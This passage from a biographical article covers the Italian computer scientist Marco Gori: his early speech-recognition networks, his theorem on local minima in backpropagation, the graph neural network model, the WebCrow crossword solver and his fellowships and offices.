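# Marco Gori: career and research of a machine learning professor at the University of Siena

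## Education and first research in Florence, Bologna and Montreal, 1984–1995

Marco Gori is an Italian computer scientist who has taught at the University of Siena since 1995 and leads its artificial intelligence laboratory, SAILab. He began working on neural networks in the late 1980s and is best known for helping introduce graph neural networks, which take items and the links between them as input. In June 2026 the International Neural Network Society gave him its Donald Hebb Award (University of Siena, *Assegnato al professor Marco Gori il prestigioso “Donald Hebb Award” 2026*, 2026).

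### From toll machines to a doctorate

Gori graduated in electronic engineering from the University of Florence in February 1984, with a thesis on a computer in which several processors share one memory. According to the University of Siena's *Biography*, Florence gave it a best-thesis award. He then designed hardware and software for an automatic toll-collection machine at the motorway company Società Autostrade. The *Biography* dates this work to 1984–1986, while Gori's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him at the company from 1985 to 1987. In 1986 he also worked with Olivetti on an office automation system called Fiore.

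He received his doctorate from the University of Bologna in February 1990. His own records give two titles for the thesis: "Supervised Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks" in the Siena biography, and "Neural networks for automatic speech recognition" in a CV of about 2016 on file at FBK, a research foundation in Trento. Either title would fit, since he was working on both subjects at the time.

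From October 1988 to June 1989, Gori was a visiting student at the School of Computer Science of McGill University in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio was a doctoral student there. He later became one of the most prominent researchers in deep learning and, decades later, argued against Gori in an exchange about AI risk. In his McGill thesis, *Artificial Neural Networks and their Application to Sequence Recognition*, Bengio (1991) thanks Gori for six months of work in the laboratory. This independently confirms the stay, though Gori's own dates suggest it was a little longer.

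Back in Florence, Gori became an assistant professor in May 1991 ("Research Associate" in the FBK CV) and an associate professor of computer science in November 1992. He moved to Siena in November 1995.

### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network is a function built from simple connected units. Scarselli describes the most common design in *Fundamentals of artificial neural networks*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Older networks mostly used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

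Training means finding weights that bring the network's outputs close to given targets on a set of examples. A common measure of error is the squared difference between output and target, summed over the examples. Backpropagation computes how much a small change in each weight would change that error. It runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the target, and works back layer by layer using the chain rule. The result is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

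Gori's early work dealt with two weaknesses of this method. First, a feedforward network stores no information about earlier inputs, which is a drawback for speech, where sounds unfold over time. A recurrent network does store it, because its units feed back into themselves or each other, but it is harder to train. Second, training any kind of network only by steps that reduce the error can end in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better setting exists elsewhere.

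### Back-Propagation for Sequences

Recurrent networks are difficult to train because a weight affects the present error through everything the units did at earlier steps. One method, backpropagation through time, stores the activity of every unit over the whole sequence and then works back from the last step to the first. Another carries the derivatives forward as the sequence runs. But in an unrestricted network any unit can depend on any weight, so this method may have to store a number for every pair of unit and weight. Its computing time, which Bengio called "prohibitive", grows in the worst case with the square of the number of weights.

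In *BPS* (1989), Bengio, De Mori and Gori made the problem easier by restricting the network. (Renato De Mori was Bengio's thesis adviser and worked on speech recognition.) The "dynamic" units feed back only into themselves, and their other inputs come straight from the input layer. The rest are ordinary feedforward units.

Write x(t) for the internal state of a dynamic unit at step t, w for the weight on its loop, and u(t) for one of its inputs, which has weight v. Then

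x(t) = w · x(t−1) + v · u(t) + the other weighted inputs.

To adjust v, the program needs to know how x(t) changes when v changes. Call this derivative p(t). Differentiating the line above gives

p(t) = w · p(t−1) + u(t).

So the program can compute p from its previous value and the current input, without storing earlier inputs. The rule for the loop weight has the same form, with x(t−1) in place of u(t). The gradient for v is p(t) multiplied by the sensitivity of the current error to x(t), which ordinary backpropagation through the upper layers supplies. For fixed weights, the calculation is exact because a unit's earlier states affect the current error only through its current state. This would no longer be true if dynamic units fed one another.

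The method keeps one running derivative per weight, however long the sequence, so memory and computing time per step are of the same order as for backpropagation in a feedforward network. The program can also update the weights after every step, whereas backpropagation through time must first process the whole sequence.

The restriction gives the network a short memory. If a linear unit with a loop weight of 0.5 receives a single input of 1, that input contributes 0.5 to the state after one step, 0.25 after two and less than 0.001 after ten. Loop weights nearer 1 lengthen the memory, but weights above 1 make the effect of old inputs grow without limit, and Bengio's thesis shows how to cap the weight to prevent this. The same factor w multiplies the old part of p(t), so training also takes little account of inputs from long ago. Bengio, De Mori and Gori (1992), in *Learning the dynamic nature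 of speech with back-propagation for sequences*, describe this as "forgetting behavior" and consider the networks well suited to recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Forgetting does little harm when the sound lasts a fraction of a second, but it would be a problem for a whole sentence.

The Siena repository lists the three names on the 1989 paper alphabetically, but Bengio, De Mori and Cardin cite it with Gori first in *Speaker Independent Speech Recognition with Neural Networks and Speech Knowledge*. Bengio counted the algorithm among the main theoretical contributions of his thesis and said he had developed it jointly with Gori. He also noted there that Michael Mozer had independently found a similar model, "focused" back-propagation, and that a forward method by Kuhn was related when limited to the same kind of network.

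The main test was a small but hard speech task, telling the spoken letter "b" from "d" regardless of the speaker. Thirty men and thirty women said each letter twice. The group used fifty speakers for training and the other ten for testing. Every 10 milliseconds the network received 94 numbers describing the sound. Most gave the energy in 39 frequency bands, at that moment and 10 milliseconds earlier, and the rest were measures such as overall energy and the rate at which the signal crossed zero. The group compared a recurrent network, which had dynamic units, with a feedforward one. Both had ten hidden units and started from the same feedforward weights. On the test speakers, the recurrent network had an error rate of 3.45% and the feedforward network 6.9%.

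The halved error comes from a test of only 40 recordings, with ten speakers each saying two letters twice. If the percentages count recordings, the two networks differ by one or two of them. The result is encouraging and fits the expectation that consonants differ in how they change over time, but the test is too small to show much more.

Bengio, De Mori and Cardin also used the algorithm to tell "m" from "n". Their first attempt, a plain feedforward network, had a 15% error rate on the test set. They then redesigned the first stage to look for the transition from vowel to nasal, and trained a second network on its output with Back-Propagation for Sequences, to retain this brief clue for as long as the sound lasted. The error rate fell to 2.63%, or one of the 38 test recordings. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear from the experiment how much of the gain came from the recurrent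 part. The group attributed most of it to the knowledge of phonetics built into the design.

Gori took the method back to Italy. With Piero Cosi of the National Research Council in Padua, Paolo Frasconi in Florence and another colleague, he tried an extended version on ten easily confused Italian sounds, including "bi", "di", "pi" and "ti". For *Automatic Recognition of Italian I-Set by Recurrent Neural Networks*, seven men repeated each sound five times. The group trained the network on six speakers and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each speaker. The average error was 35.6%, ranging from 22% to 48% depending on the speaker, compared with 90% for random guessing. The group made the task harder by giving the network a target only just before the end of the consonant, which gave up the clues in the transition to the vowel. It did not test a feedforward network for comparison,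 so the result doesn't show how much recurrence helped.

### When backpropagation gets stuck

Gori's best-known work from his Florence years is theoretical. In *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation* (1992), he and Alberto Tesi, also at the University of Florence, studied when gradient descent is sure to find the best weights and when it isn't. The university's repository lists 557 Scopus citations for the paper.

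Gori and Tesi began with a simple example in which backpropagation stops before it has learned all the training examples, even though weights with zero error exist. A later review, *Optimal Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bianchini and Gori, 1996), illustrates how this can happen with a case based on XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four XOR cases are the corners of a square, with target 1 at (0,1) and (1,0) and target 0 at (0,0) and (1,1). The example adds a fifth point in the centre, (0.5, 0.5), with target 0.

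A network with two hidden units can, roughly speaking, draw two straight lines across the square and treat the strip between them differently from the rest. A strip along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) solves the problem because it contains all three points with target 0 and leaves out the other two. For plain XOR, a strip along the other diagonal works just as well, but it fails with the fifth point because the centre lies exactly between (0,1) and (1,0) and ends up on the wrong side. A network that starts near this second arrangement gets stuck there because, according to lecture slides from the University of Siena, moving the boundary increases the error. Any shift that pushes the centre out of the strip also pushes out at least one of the corners that belong inside. A third hidden unit helps, according to vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, which documents a small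 program that reproduces the problem.

Gori and Tesi then looked for conditions that rule such traps out. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, restate their first theorem. It covers feedforward networks of any depth with squared error and an activation function that, like the sigmoid, is smooth, always rising and bounded, and levels off in a suitable way. Take any setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a global minimum, meaning that no setting anywhere is better, if two things hold:

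- Every weight matrix after the first has full rank, equal to the number of units in the layer it feeds. This is possible only if the network is a pyramid, with no layer larger than the one before it from the first hidden layer up.
- The error signals at the first hidden layer cannot cancel out. An error signal is the derivative of the error with respect to a unit's summed input, for one example. If these signals, multiplied by the inputs and added over all examples, come to zero (and their plain sum does as well), then every single one of them must be zero.

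The proof works up through the network, in the opposite direction to backpropagation. The sums in the second condition are the gradient for the first layer of weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum). Where that gradient is zero, the condition makes every error signal in the first hidden layer zero too. Backpropagation computes those signals by multiplying the signals of the layer above by a weight matrix and by the slope of the activation function. The slope is never zero, and multiplying by a full-rank matrix gives all zeros only if the signals were all zero. So the signals in the layer above are also zero, and so on up to the output. There the signal is the gap between output and target times a slope, so the gap must be zero and the network fits every example perfectly.

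The second condition can't be checked before training because the error signals depend on all the weights, and Gori and Tesi themselves wrote that "it is quite hard to understand its practical meaning". It holds automatically in some cases, such as when the training examples are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But that limits the number of examples to the number of inputs plus one, so with images of 100 pixels, the guarantee would cover at most 101 images.

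The paper's abstract covers linearly separable classes, which a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can divide. The Siena slides give the version for one hidden layer, with one output per class and a separate group of hidden units for each output. If the targets are the extreme values of the sigmoid, each output is always too low for examples of its class and too high for all others, so the error signals at any of its hidden units have one sign for the class and the opposite sign for the rest. A flat boundary also gives the class and the rest opposite signs, so the product of the two has the same sign for every example. The products therefore can't cancel, and their total can be zero only if each one is zero. If hidden units served several classes, their signals would mix and the argument would no longer hold.

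The theorem also fails if the targets lie inside the sigmoid's range, because an output can then overshoot and the signal changes sign. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a history of the field, describes 1989 work by Brady and colleagues in which backpropagation failed to find the boundary even on linearly separable data. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee fast learning. With sigmoid outputs and extreme targets, a perfect fit needs infinitely large weights, as noted in the Siena slides, and the error surface gets very flat as the weights grow.

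According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, Gori and Tesi's guarantee for linearly separable data may no longer be relevant, since many other models can handle such data. A perceptron, the single-layer network of the 1950s, is enough. In Gori and Tesi's experiments, multilayer networks did better than perceptrons on new examples. That is a reason to use them on separable data, but the theorem doesn't prove this advantage. Gori later conceded that the guarantee was limited. In *Learning Efficiently with Neural Networks*, he, Frasconi and Sperduti described the restriction to linearly separable patterns as putting generality aside in favour of "easy" problems. They wrote that the known alternative was to add hidden units or inputs, at the risk of doing badly on new examples.

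Outside the easy cases, even very small networks can have false local minima. Sontag and Sussmann, in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, built a set of 125 training examples that produces one in a network with no hidden layer and only four weights and a threshold. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed that the number of local minima for one sigmoid unit can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For recurrent networks, Bianchini, Gori and Maggini (1994), in *On the problem of local minima in recurrent neural networks*, found conditions that exclude local minima, but also showed that the known bad examples for feedforward networks have recurrent counterparts.

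The theorem became relevant again when networks grew very large. Nguyen and Hein moved its demanding condition from the input to a hidden layer. They showed that almost all local minima are global if some hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and the network narrows from there on. The original data need not be separable, because a layer that wide will almost always make the examples linearly independent, and the 1992 argument then applies to the layers above it with little change. Petzka and Sminchisescu also note that Gori and Tesi needed an extremely wide input layer, whereas the newer result allows the wide layer to come later in the network.

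This is still a strong requirement. Nguyen and Hein's own examples of wide networks in use had 10,000 hidden units for 50,000 training examples and 400,000 for 1.1 million, well below what their theorem requires, and they could only conjecture that its conclusion holds for such networks. The qualifier "almost" is also needed, because under some assumptions even wide networks have local minima that are not global.

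## Siena from 1995: graph neural networks, students, fellowships and offices

Gori moved to Siena as an associate professor in November 1995 and became a full professor there in February 2000, according to his University of Siena biography. His IEEE Xplore author profile gives the same date for the move, but his CV at FBK places him in Florence in 1995. The CV also lists his qualification for a full professorship, through the University of Trento, in November 1999. He still teaches, and his Siena staff page lists first-year courses for 2026/27 in computer engineering and in artificial intelligence and automation.

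Gori founded SAILab at Siena, according to the university. The former doctoral students listed in his FBK CV include Marco Maggini, Franco Scarselli, Monica Bianchini and Michelangelo Diligenti, who all became his colleagues in Siena, and Paolo Frasconi and Simone Marinai, who stayed in Florence. Diligenti had also worked as an engineer at Google.

Much of the group came from Florence. Maggini, now a full professor, received his doctorate there in 1995 and joined Siena a year later (SAILab, *Marco Maggini*). Scarselli also received his doctorate from Florence in 1995 (SAILab, *Franco Scarselli*). Edmondo Trentin, whom the CV does not mention, wrote a thesis on speech recognition at Florence under Gori and has worked in Siena since December 2000, according to his University of Siena page.

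### From sequences to trees

The networks Gori trained on speech processed a sequence one moment at a time. Many other kinds of data have branches. In a logical formula, for example, a function can have several arguments, each of which may be another function with its own arguments. Frasconi, Gori and Sperduti extended recurrent networks to such branching data in *A General Framework for Adaptive Processing of Data Structures* (1998). Alessandro Sperduti was then at the University of Pisa.

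In the 1998 framework, each item, or node, has a label describing it. Its state depends on that label and on the states of its children, the nodes its outgoing links point to, rather than on a single previous state. The program starts with the nodes that have no children and works up to a node from which paths lead to all the others. That node's state summarises the whole structure, so another network can use it to classify the formula or molecule. A sequence is the special case in which each node has at most one child.

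The program makes one copy of the network for each node in a structure, all with the same weights, and connects the copies in the same way as the nodes. The result is a large feedforward network that ordinary backpropagation can train. Frasconi and colleagues called these networks recursive.

A simpler option would be to write the tree out as a sequence and give it to a recurrent network. Frasconi and colleagues objected that even short trees produce long sequences, and recurrent networks have trouble learning from inputs far back in a sequence. A full binary tree with ten levels below the root has 2,047 nodes, although no node is more than ten links from the root. They also objected that writing out the tree breaks up regularities in the data, because nodes that are close together in the tree can end up far apart in the sequence.

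Others had worked on the problem before. Frasconi and colleagues credited Geoffrey Hinton with the idea of compressing a structure into a fixed set of numbers, and Jordan Pollack and Tony Plate with concrete ways of doing it. In 1996, Andreas Küchler and Christoph Goller had applied recurrent networks to symbolic structures, and in 1997, Sperduti and Antonina Starita had published a method for classifying structures with neural networks.

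Recursive networks need a starting point, so they can't directly handle data with loops. If two web pages link to each other, each page's state depends on the other's, so neither can be computed first. The same problem arises with links that have no direction, such as the bonds between atoms.

### The graph neural network

In *The Graph Neural Network Model* (2009), Scarselli, Gori, Ah Chung Tsoi, Markus Hagenbuchner and Gabriele Monfardini solved this by letting the states depend on each other and computing them all together. Their model takes any graph (a set of nodes and the links between them), with or without loops or directed links.

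Each node n has a label l(n), such as the type of atom, and a state x(n), which is a short list of numbers. The state equation is

x(n) = f(l(n), labels of n's links, states of n's neighbours, labels of n's neighbours).

The output equation then gives the model's answer for that node:

o(n) = g(x(n), l(n)).

Both f and g contain adjustable weights, and the basic model uses the same f and g at every node. In practice, the group built f as a sum with one term per neighbour. The same function h computes each term from the labels of the two nodes, the label of their link, and the neighbour's state. A sum works for any number of neighbours and does not depend on their order. For a question about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is harmful, the program reads the output at one chosen node.

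Take three nodes A, B and C in a line, with labels 1, 0 and 0. Let each node's state be its label plus half the average of its neighbours' states. Then

x(A) = 1 + ½ · x(B)

x(B) = 0 + ½ · (x(A) + x(C)) / 2

x(C) = 0 + ½ · x(B)

The program can start with all states at zero and apply the three equations repeatedly, each time using the values from the previous round.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
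| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.156 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Final values | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A's label reaches B in round 2 and C in round 3, although A and C have no direct link. B and C have the same label but end up with different states because B is closer to A. A network that received only the labels could not distinguish B from C.

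The factor of one half makes the states settle. Suppose two people start from different states, and the largest gap between their values at any node is 1. That gap is at most ½ after one round, at most ¼ after two, and so on, so both converge to the same values. If the factor were 1, the equations would require x(B) = x(B) + ½, which has no solution, and the states would grow forever.

Scarselli and colleagues required the same property of the model as a whole. Write F for the operation that updates all states at once. F is a contraction if there is a number μ below 1 such that, for any two sets of states x and y,

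‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ μ · ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars measure size. A theorem by Stefan Banach then guarantees that there is exactly one set of states that satisfies the equations, and that repeated updating approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. In the group's experiments, 5 to 15 rounds were generally enough.

The group had two ways of enforcing the condition. In the linear version, h multiplies the neighbour's state by a matrix and adds a constant. Two small neural networks compute the matrix and the constant from the labels, and a scaling factor keeps the matrices small enough whatever the weights are. In the nonlinear version, h is itself a feedforward network, and the program adds a penalty to the error whenever the states respond too strongly to one another. The penalty cannot rule out violations, but they were rare in the experiments.

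### Training

To train the model, the program updates the states until they barely change, computes the gradient of the error and adjusts the weights, then starts again. Backpropagation through time could supply the gradient, but it requires storing every round, which takes a lot of memory if the graph is a large part of the web. Scarselli and colleagues instead adapted a method that Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda had each published in 1987. Another round would leave the settled states unchanged, so the program can store only the final ones.

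The program then passes error signals back along the links. Write z for the list of signals, b for the direct effect of each state on the error through g, and J for the table of derivatives showing how each new state responds to each old one. The program repeats

z ← z · J + b

until z settles, which the contraction condition also guarantees. In the example, suppose the error rises by 1 for every unit increase in C's state and does not depend directly on the other two. The signals settle at 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 7/6 for C. The figure for A makes sense, since its label of 1 had contributed exactly 1/6 to C's state. To get the gradient for a weight in f, the program multiplies each node's signal by the effect of the weight on that node's update and adds up the results. Ordinary backpropagation covers the weights in g.

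The contraction condition also ensures that the error has a well-defined gradient, provided f and g are smooth. In a general network with feedback, a tiny change in a weight can make the states jump to a different resting point, and the gradient is undefined where that happens. Under the contraction condition there is only one resting point, so the states can't jump to another.

### What the experiments found

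To test whether the model uses the links between nodes, Scarselli and colleagues inserted a small graph into larger random graphs and trained the model to mark the nodes belonging to it. They used 600 graphs, split equally between training, choosing the best version and testing. Each node's label was a whole number from 0 to 10 with random noise added. Averaged over graphs of different sizes, the nonlinear version classified 87.3% of the nodes correctly and the linear version 86.5%, compared with 77.2% for a feedforward network that received only each node's own label.

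The ten-percentage-point gap is good evidence that the links helped, because the labels alone were not enough to reach the higher score. It is weak evidence of how the model compares with other graph methods. The group acknowledged that specialised algorithms were faster and more accurate at this task, but expected its own approach to adapt more easily to variations, such as graphs with errors.

The group also tested the model on a standard chemistry benchmark of 230 compounds, some of which cause genetic mutations. Atoms were the nodes, about 26 per molecule on average, and bonds were the links. On molecules left out of training, the model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the best other method the group listed for the full set. On a subset of 42 compounds that earlier chemists had found hard to predict, it reached 96%, compared with 85% for the best alternative. On the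 other 188, it reached 94.3%, slightly below the best result of 95.8%.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new model because it received hand-coded information about the molecules' structure that the competing methods on the full set and the hard subset did not have. The hard subset is also so small that one molecule accounts for more than two percentage points. The model was clearly competitive, but the benchmark does not show how much of its lead came from the way it processes graphs.

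### What the contraction condition costs

The condition that makes the states settle also weakens signals over distance, much as the early speech networks lost information about old sounds. With the rule from the example, a label of 1 can add at most 1/512 to the state of a node ten links away. A factor closer to 1 would carry the signal further, but the states would take longer to settle. Scarselli later worked on this problem with two colleagues. His web page, *The Graph Neural Network model*, lists their 2012 paper on using several layers of graph neural networks to learn long-range dependencies.

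The linear version always satisfies the condition but was usually less accurate. The nonlinear version can represent more functions, but training has to avoid weights that break the condition, and checking for this takes more computation as the states get longer. Both versions also take extra computing time because they need repeated rounds of updating before every change to the weights.

Scarselli, Gori and colleagues (2009) proved in *Computational capabilities of graph neural networks* that the model can approximate most practically useful functions on graphs as closely as desired. The exception involves certain symmetrical graphs. If all labels are the same, for example, the model cannot tell a ring of three nodes from a ring of six. It gives every node in both rings the same state, because each node has two neighbours, each of those has two neighbours, and so on. The proof shows that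 suitable weights exist for the functions the model can approximate, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

Other models did without the contraction condition. Alessio Micheli's *Neural Network for Graphs* (2009), which came out two months after the Siena paper, also handles graphs with loops. It adds units one after another and has no feedback, so nothing needs to settle. The gated graph networks of Yujia Li and colleagues (2016) kept the repeated updates but stopped after a fixed number of rounds and trained by backpropagation through time. The graph convolutional networks of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling (2017) use a small, fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A fixed number of rounds always gives a definite answer, even if further rounds would change it, but information can travel only as many links as there are rounds.

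Gori's group later looked for a way to keep the resting point with less computation. In 2020, Gori and four colleagues published *A Lagrangian Approach to Information Propagation in Graph Neural Networks*, which treats the state equations as constraints to satisfy gradually during training. The program therefore no longer has to let the states settle before each change to the weights.

### Who introduced it, and who named it

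Scarselli, Tsoi and colleagues (2004) called their model a "graph neural network (GNN)" in *Graphical-Based Learning Environments for Pattern Recognition*, a paper on which Gori was the third of four authors. His 2005 conference paper, *A new model for learning in graph domains* (Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli, 2005), also presents the model under this name. Gori's biographies credit the 2005 paper with the first ideas for the model and with coining the term, although the 2004 paper had already used it.

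The 2004 paper already contains the model's name, the state and output equations, the contraction condition, both ways of enforcing it, and a training method that stores only the settled states. It also reports early versions of the experiment with hidden graphs. The 2009 paper added a fuller analysis and more tests. Gori can fairly claim a part in introducing and naming the model, but both came before the 2005 paper.

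Several people share the credit for the graph neural network model. Scarselli is the first author of the 2004 paper and both 2009 papers, while Gori is first author only of the 2005 paper. Tsoi and Hagenbuchner worked in Australia, and according to the 2009 paper, the initial work took place while Scarselli was visiting the University of Wollongong on an Australian research grant. Tsoi and Hagenbuchner also co-wrote several of the application papers that Scarselli lists, including papers on ranking web pages and detecting web spam. Scarselli and Monfardini wrote the original MATLAB software, according to SAILab's *Overview of the Graph Neural Network model*, and doctoral students at the laboratory produced newer versions in 2018 and 2020.

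The model also drew on earlier work outside the group. In Hopfield networks and cellular neural networks, both from the 1980s, connected units update one another until they reach a stable state. Google's PageRank scores each web page based on the scores of the pages linking to it, with a damping factor that serves the same purpose as the one half in the example. The 2004 paper presents the new model as a generalisation of such methods and of recursive networks. According to the paper, Diligenti, Gori and Maggini had used a similar two-stage training method for scoring web pages in 2003.

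By March 2026, the citation database Scopus had counted 8,066 citations of *The graph neural network model*, more than fourteen times as many as for Gori's 1992 paper on local minima. Many of the researchers who cite it use graph networks that work differently from the 2009 model.

### Fellowships

Gori is a fellow of four organisations, two of which are professional bodies that cover much more than neural networks or Europe's AI community.

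The IEEE, an international engineering institute, elects fellows for "technical, educational, and leadership achievements", according to IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 2001*. Gori's papers list him as a Senior Member in September 1998 and as a Fellow by January 2009, when the graph neural network paper appeared in print.

The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) made Gori a fellow in 2014 for "contributions to neural networks and machine learning models for pattern recognition" (IAPR (2014)). The association awards the title every two years for scientific work and service to it, and may name no more than 0.25% of its members as new fellows each time, according to IAPR's *Fellows*.

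Gori became a fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) when it was still called ECCAI. The association started the fellowship programme in 1999 to honour significant, sustained contributions to AI in Europe, as the VUB AI Lab in Brussels explains. At most 3% of European AI researchers can hold the title, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed EurAI Fellow 2021* (2021). An older biography at the University of Siena lists Gori's IEEE and ECCAI fellowships but not his IAPR one, which suggests that he received the European fellowship before 2014.

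The newest of the four organisations is ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research founded in 2018. Its fellows are established researchers who take part in its research programmes. ICAR-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, describes Gori as an ELLIS fellow and an early participant in CLAIRE, another European network of AI laboratories.

### Offices in scientific societies

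According to the FBK CV, Gori has chaired the Italian chapter of the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society and served as president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence and as secretary of the European Neural Networks Society. He also led the IAPR's technical committee on neural networks for pattern recognition. The CV gives no terms of office, but it dates from about 2016, so he had taken up all four posts by then. ICAR-CNR also mentions the Italian presidency and the IEEE chapter.

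Gori wrote the report on the IEEE's 2022 world congress on computational intelligence with Piero Bonissone and Sperduti, his co-author from 1998. The dblp database lists the report among his journal articles.

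## Crosswords, the web and learning from constraints, 2004–2023

While working on the graph neural network, Gori also led a crossword project with two of his students in Siena, Marco Ernandes and Giovanni Angelini. Their program, WebCrow, searched the web for answers, and *Nature* ran a short news item about the idea in October 2004. His main research then turned to combining uncertain evidence with rules that the answer should obey, a problem that crosswords also pose on a small scale.

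### How WebCrow solves a crossword

Unlike chess, where a program can list every legal move, crosswords have clues that can refer to almost anything. *A Web-Based Agent Challenges Human Experts on Crosswords* (Ernandes, Angelini and Gori, 2008) gives the example of "ship", which answers both "Cutter or clipper" and "Bottle filler".

WebCrow first listed candidate answers for every clue, then filled the grid. This two-step design came from Proverb, an earlier solver for American crosswords by Michael Littman and colleagues. Proverb relied on a large database of old clues and on specialised databases for subjects such as films and geography. WebCrow had dictionaries and a smaller clue database, with about 5,000 American and 900 Italian puzzles, but took its general knowledge from the web. This made it easier to adapt to other languages.

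The program first estimates what kind of word the answer is. For "Phlebitis targets" (veins), it might give a 70% chance to a plural common noun, 25% to a singular one and 5% to a name. It makes a similar estimate for the subject, in this case probably medicine. It then searches Google with several versions of the clue, changing the word forms and adding synonyms or broader terms, and scans 20 to 30 of the short excerpts in the results. These are often enough to find a name, such as the "Leona" of "Hotelier Helmsley". If the excerpts contain no good candidate, the program downloads whole pages. For "As an old record" (scratchy), a passage deep in a page about "old scratchy classics" could supply the answer.

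WebCrow scores each candidate on how often it appears, relative to how common the word is in general, and on how close it appears to the words of the clue. It ranks candidates of the expected grammatical type and subject higher. It keeps unlikely candidates because deleting a correct answer at this stage would make the grid harder to fill. Finally, it merges the web candidates with those from the dictionaries and old puzzles, using settings learned from examples.

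The crossing letters then change the ranking. Suppose the list for "Bottle filler" gives "wine" a probability of 0.6 and "ship" 0.4, and the list for the clue crossing the first square gives S a probability of 0.9 there and W 0.1. Multiplying each word's probability by that of its first letter gives 0.06 for "wine" and 0.36 for "ship". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.14 and 0.86, which puts "ship" first.

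Each change to a word's probability affects the words that cross it, so WebCrow passes the adjustments through the whole grid. It then uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the filled grid with the highest total of adjusted word probabilities.

When the right answer is on none of the lists, WebCrow can build a word from the letters already in the grid, based on which sequences of letters are common in the language. This word can be wrong, as in one puzzle where the program entered "acme" for the clue "What is to be done?!" and the answer was "ahme".

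### Tests and contests

Ernandes, Angelini and Gori (2005) reported that a preliminary version of WebCrow, their crossword-solving program, got 80% of the words and over 90% of the letters right on crosswords that expert solvers find easy. The full test set had 60 crosswords with 3,685 clues. The program had 15 minutes per puzzle, with up to ten for finding candidate answers and up to five for filling the grid.

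The best-known contest took place on 30 August 2006 in Riva del Garda, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). WebCrow faced 25 people at the conference and 53 online, who could use the internet and reference works. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of five puzzles: two Italian, two American and one with clues in both languages. On each puzzle, competitors scored one point for each percent of words correct, ten more if everything was right, and one for each minute left over.

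WebCrow scored 440 points in total, and the best human scored 319. The program came first on the American and bilingual puzzles. On the Italian ones, it came fifth of 21 at the conference and 21st of 74 including the online players.

The format helped WebCrow a lot in winning overall, because few people can solve crosswords well in two languages. Ernandes and colleagues also thought WebCrow did better in the American ranking mainly because few native speakers took part. At the time, Ernandes had called the result better than expected because "there were around 15 Americans in the competition", according to *Computer defeats humans at crossword* (2006). The group's other contests, mostly against people solving in their own language, are a better measure of the program's ability.

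| Contest | Human opponents | Result for WebCrow |
|---|---|---|
| Italian puzzles, February 2006 | 181 | 55th |
| ECAI, August 2006 | 78 | 1st overall |
| Online rematch on the ECAI puzzle pool, September–October 2006 | 137 experts | better than over 70% on average |
| Difficult Italian puzzles, Florence, December 2006 | 90 | ahead of 59 |
| American puzzles, online, January 2007 | 24, of whom 20 were native speakers | 2nd |

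WebCrow usually did better than about two thirds to three quarters of the people it competed against, but it was not a champion. Proverb's developers made a similar but less direct comparison by running it on the puzzles of the 1999 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, which had 254 human competitors, without entering it in the contest.

To measure how much the web contributed, Ernandes and colleagues switched off the search module. The number of correct words fell by 49% on Italian puzzles, 33% on bilingual ones and 15% on American ones. The Italian puzzles required more encyclopaedic knowledge, and the program had fewer old Italian clues to use. The Italian puzzles also had more squares that belong to only one word, where no crossing word can correct a mistake.

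A special puzzle about artificial intelligence in *AI Magazine* was a harder test. Almost none of its 238 clues were in the database, and about 40% of its squares belonged to only one word. After the group adjusted the searches to the topic, WebCrow took 52 minutes and got 77 words right, compared with 16 when it could not search the web. It answered "intelligence" instead of "insemination" for the clue "The science of artificial ___".

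Gori's CV at FBK, written around 2016, makes the outdated claim that WebCrow and Proverb are the only programs in the world able to solve crosswords. Dr.Fill, which solves American crosswords, had appeared in 2011, and its tournament results suggest that it ranks among the top fifty solvers in the world.

### QuestIt and *Web Dragons*

Google supported WebCrow with a 2006 research award, technical help and access to its search service. The FBK CV lists two Google awards for the project, without dates. In April 2007, the work led to QuestIt, a university spin-off company for question answering. The CV lists Gori as the company's founder, while ICAR-CNR calls him a co-founder and describes the company's business as conversational agents. Ernandes, Angelini and two other former students, Ernesto Di Iorio and Leonardo Rigutini, had leading roles there.

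Gori also wrote a book about search engines, *Web Dragons: Inside the Myths of Search Engine Technology*, with the computer scientist Ian Witten and the philosopher Teresa Numerico. Morgan Kaufmann published it in November 2007. The dragons in the title are search engines, and the treasure they guard is the information on the web. People depend on a few companies to reach it, and a page that ranks low is hard to find even though it is public. The companies also keep the details of their ranking methods secret, so users cannot easily tell why they see one page and not another.

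WebCrow was an example of this dependence, since all its encyclopaedic knowledge came through Google. Gori later reused the image of the dragon in an argument about the concentration of data.

### Learning from constraints

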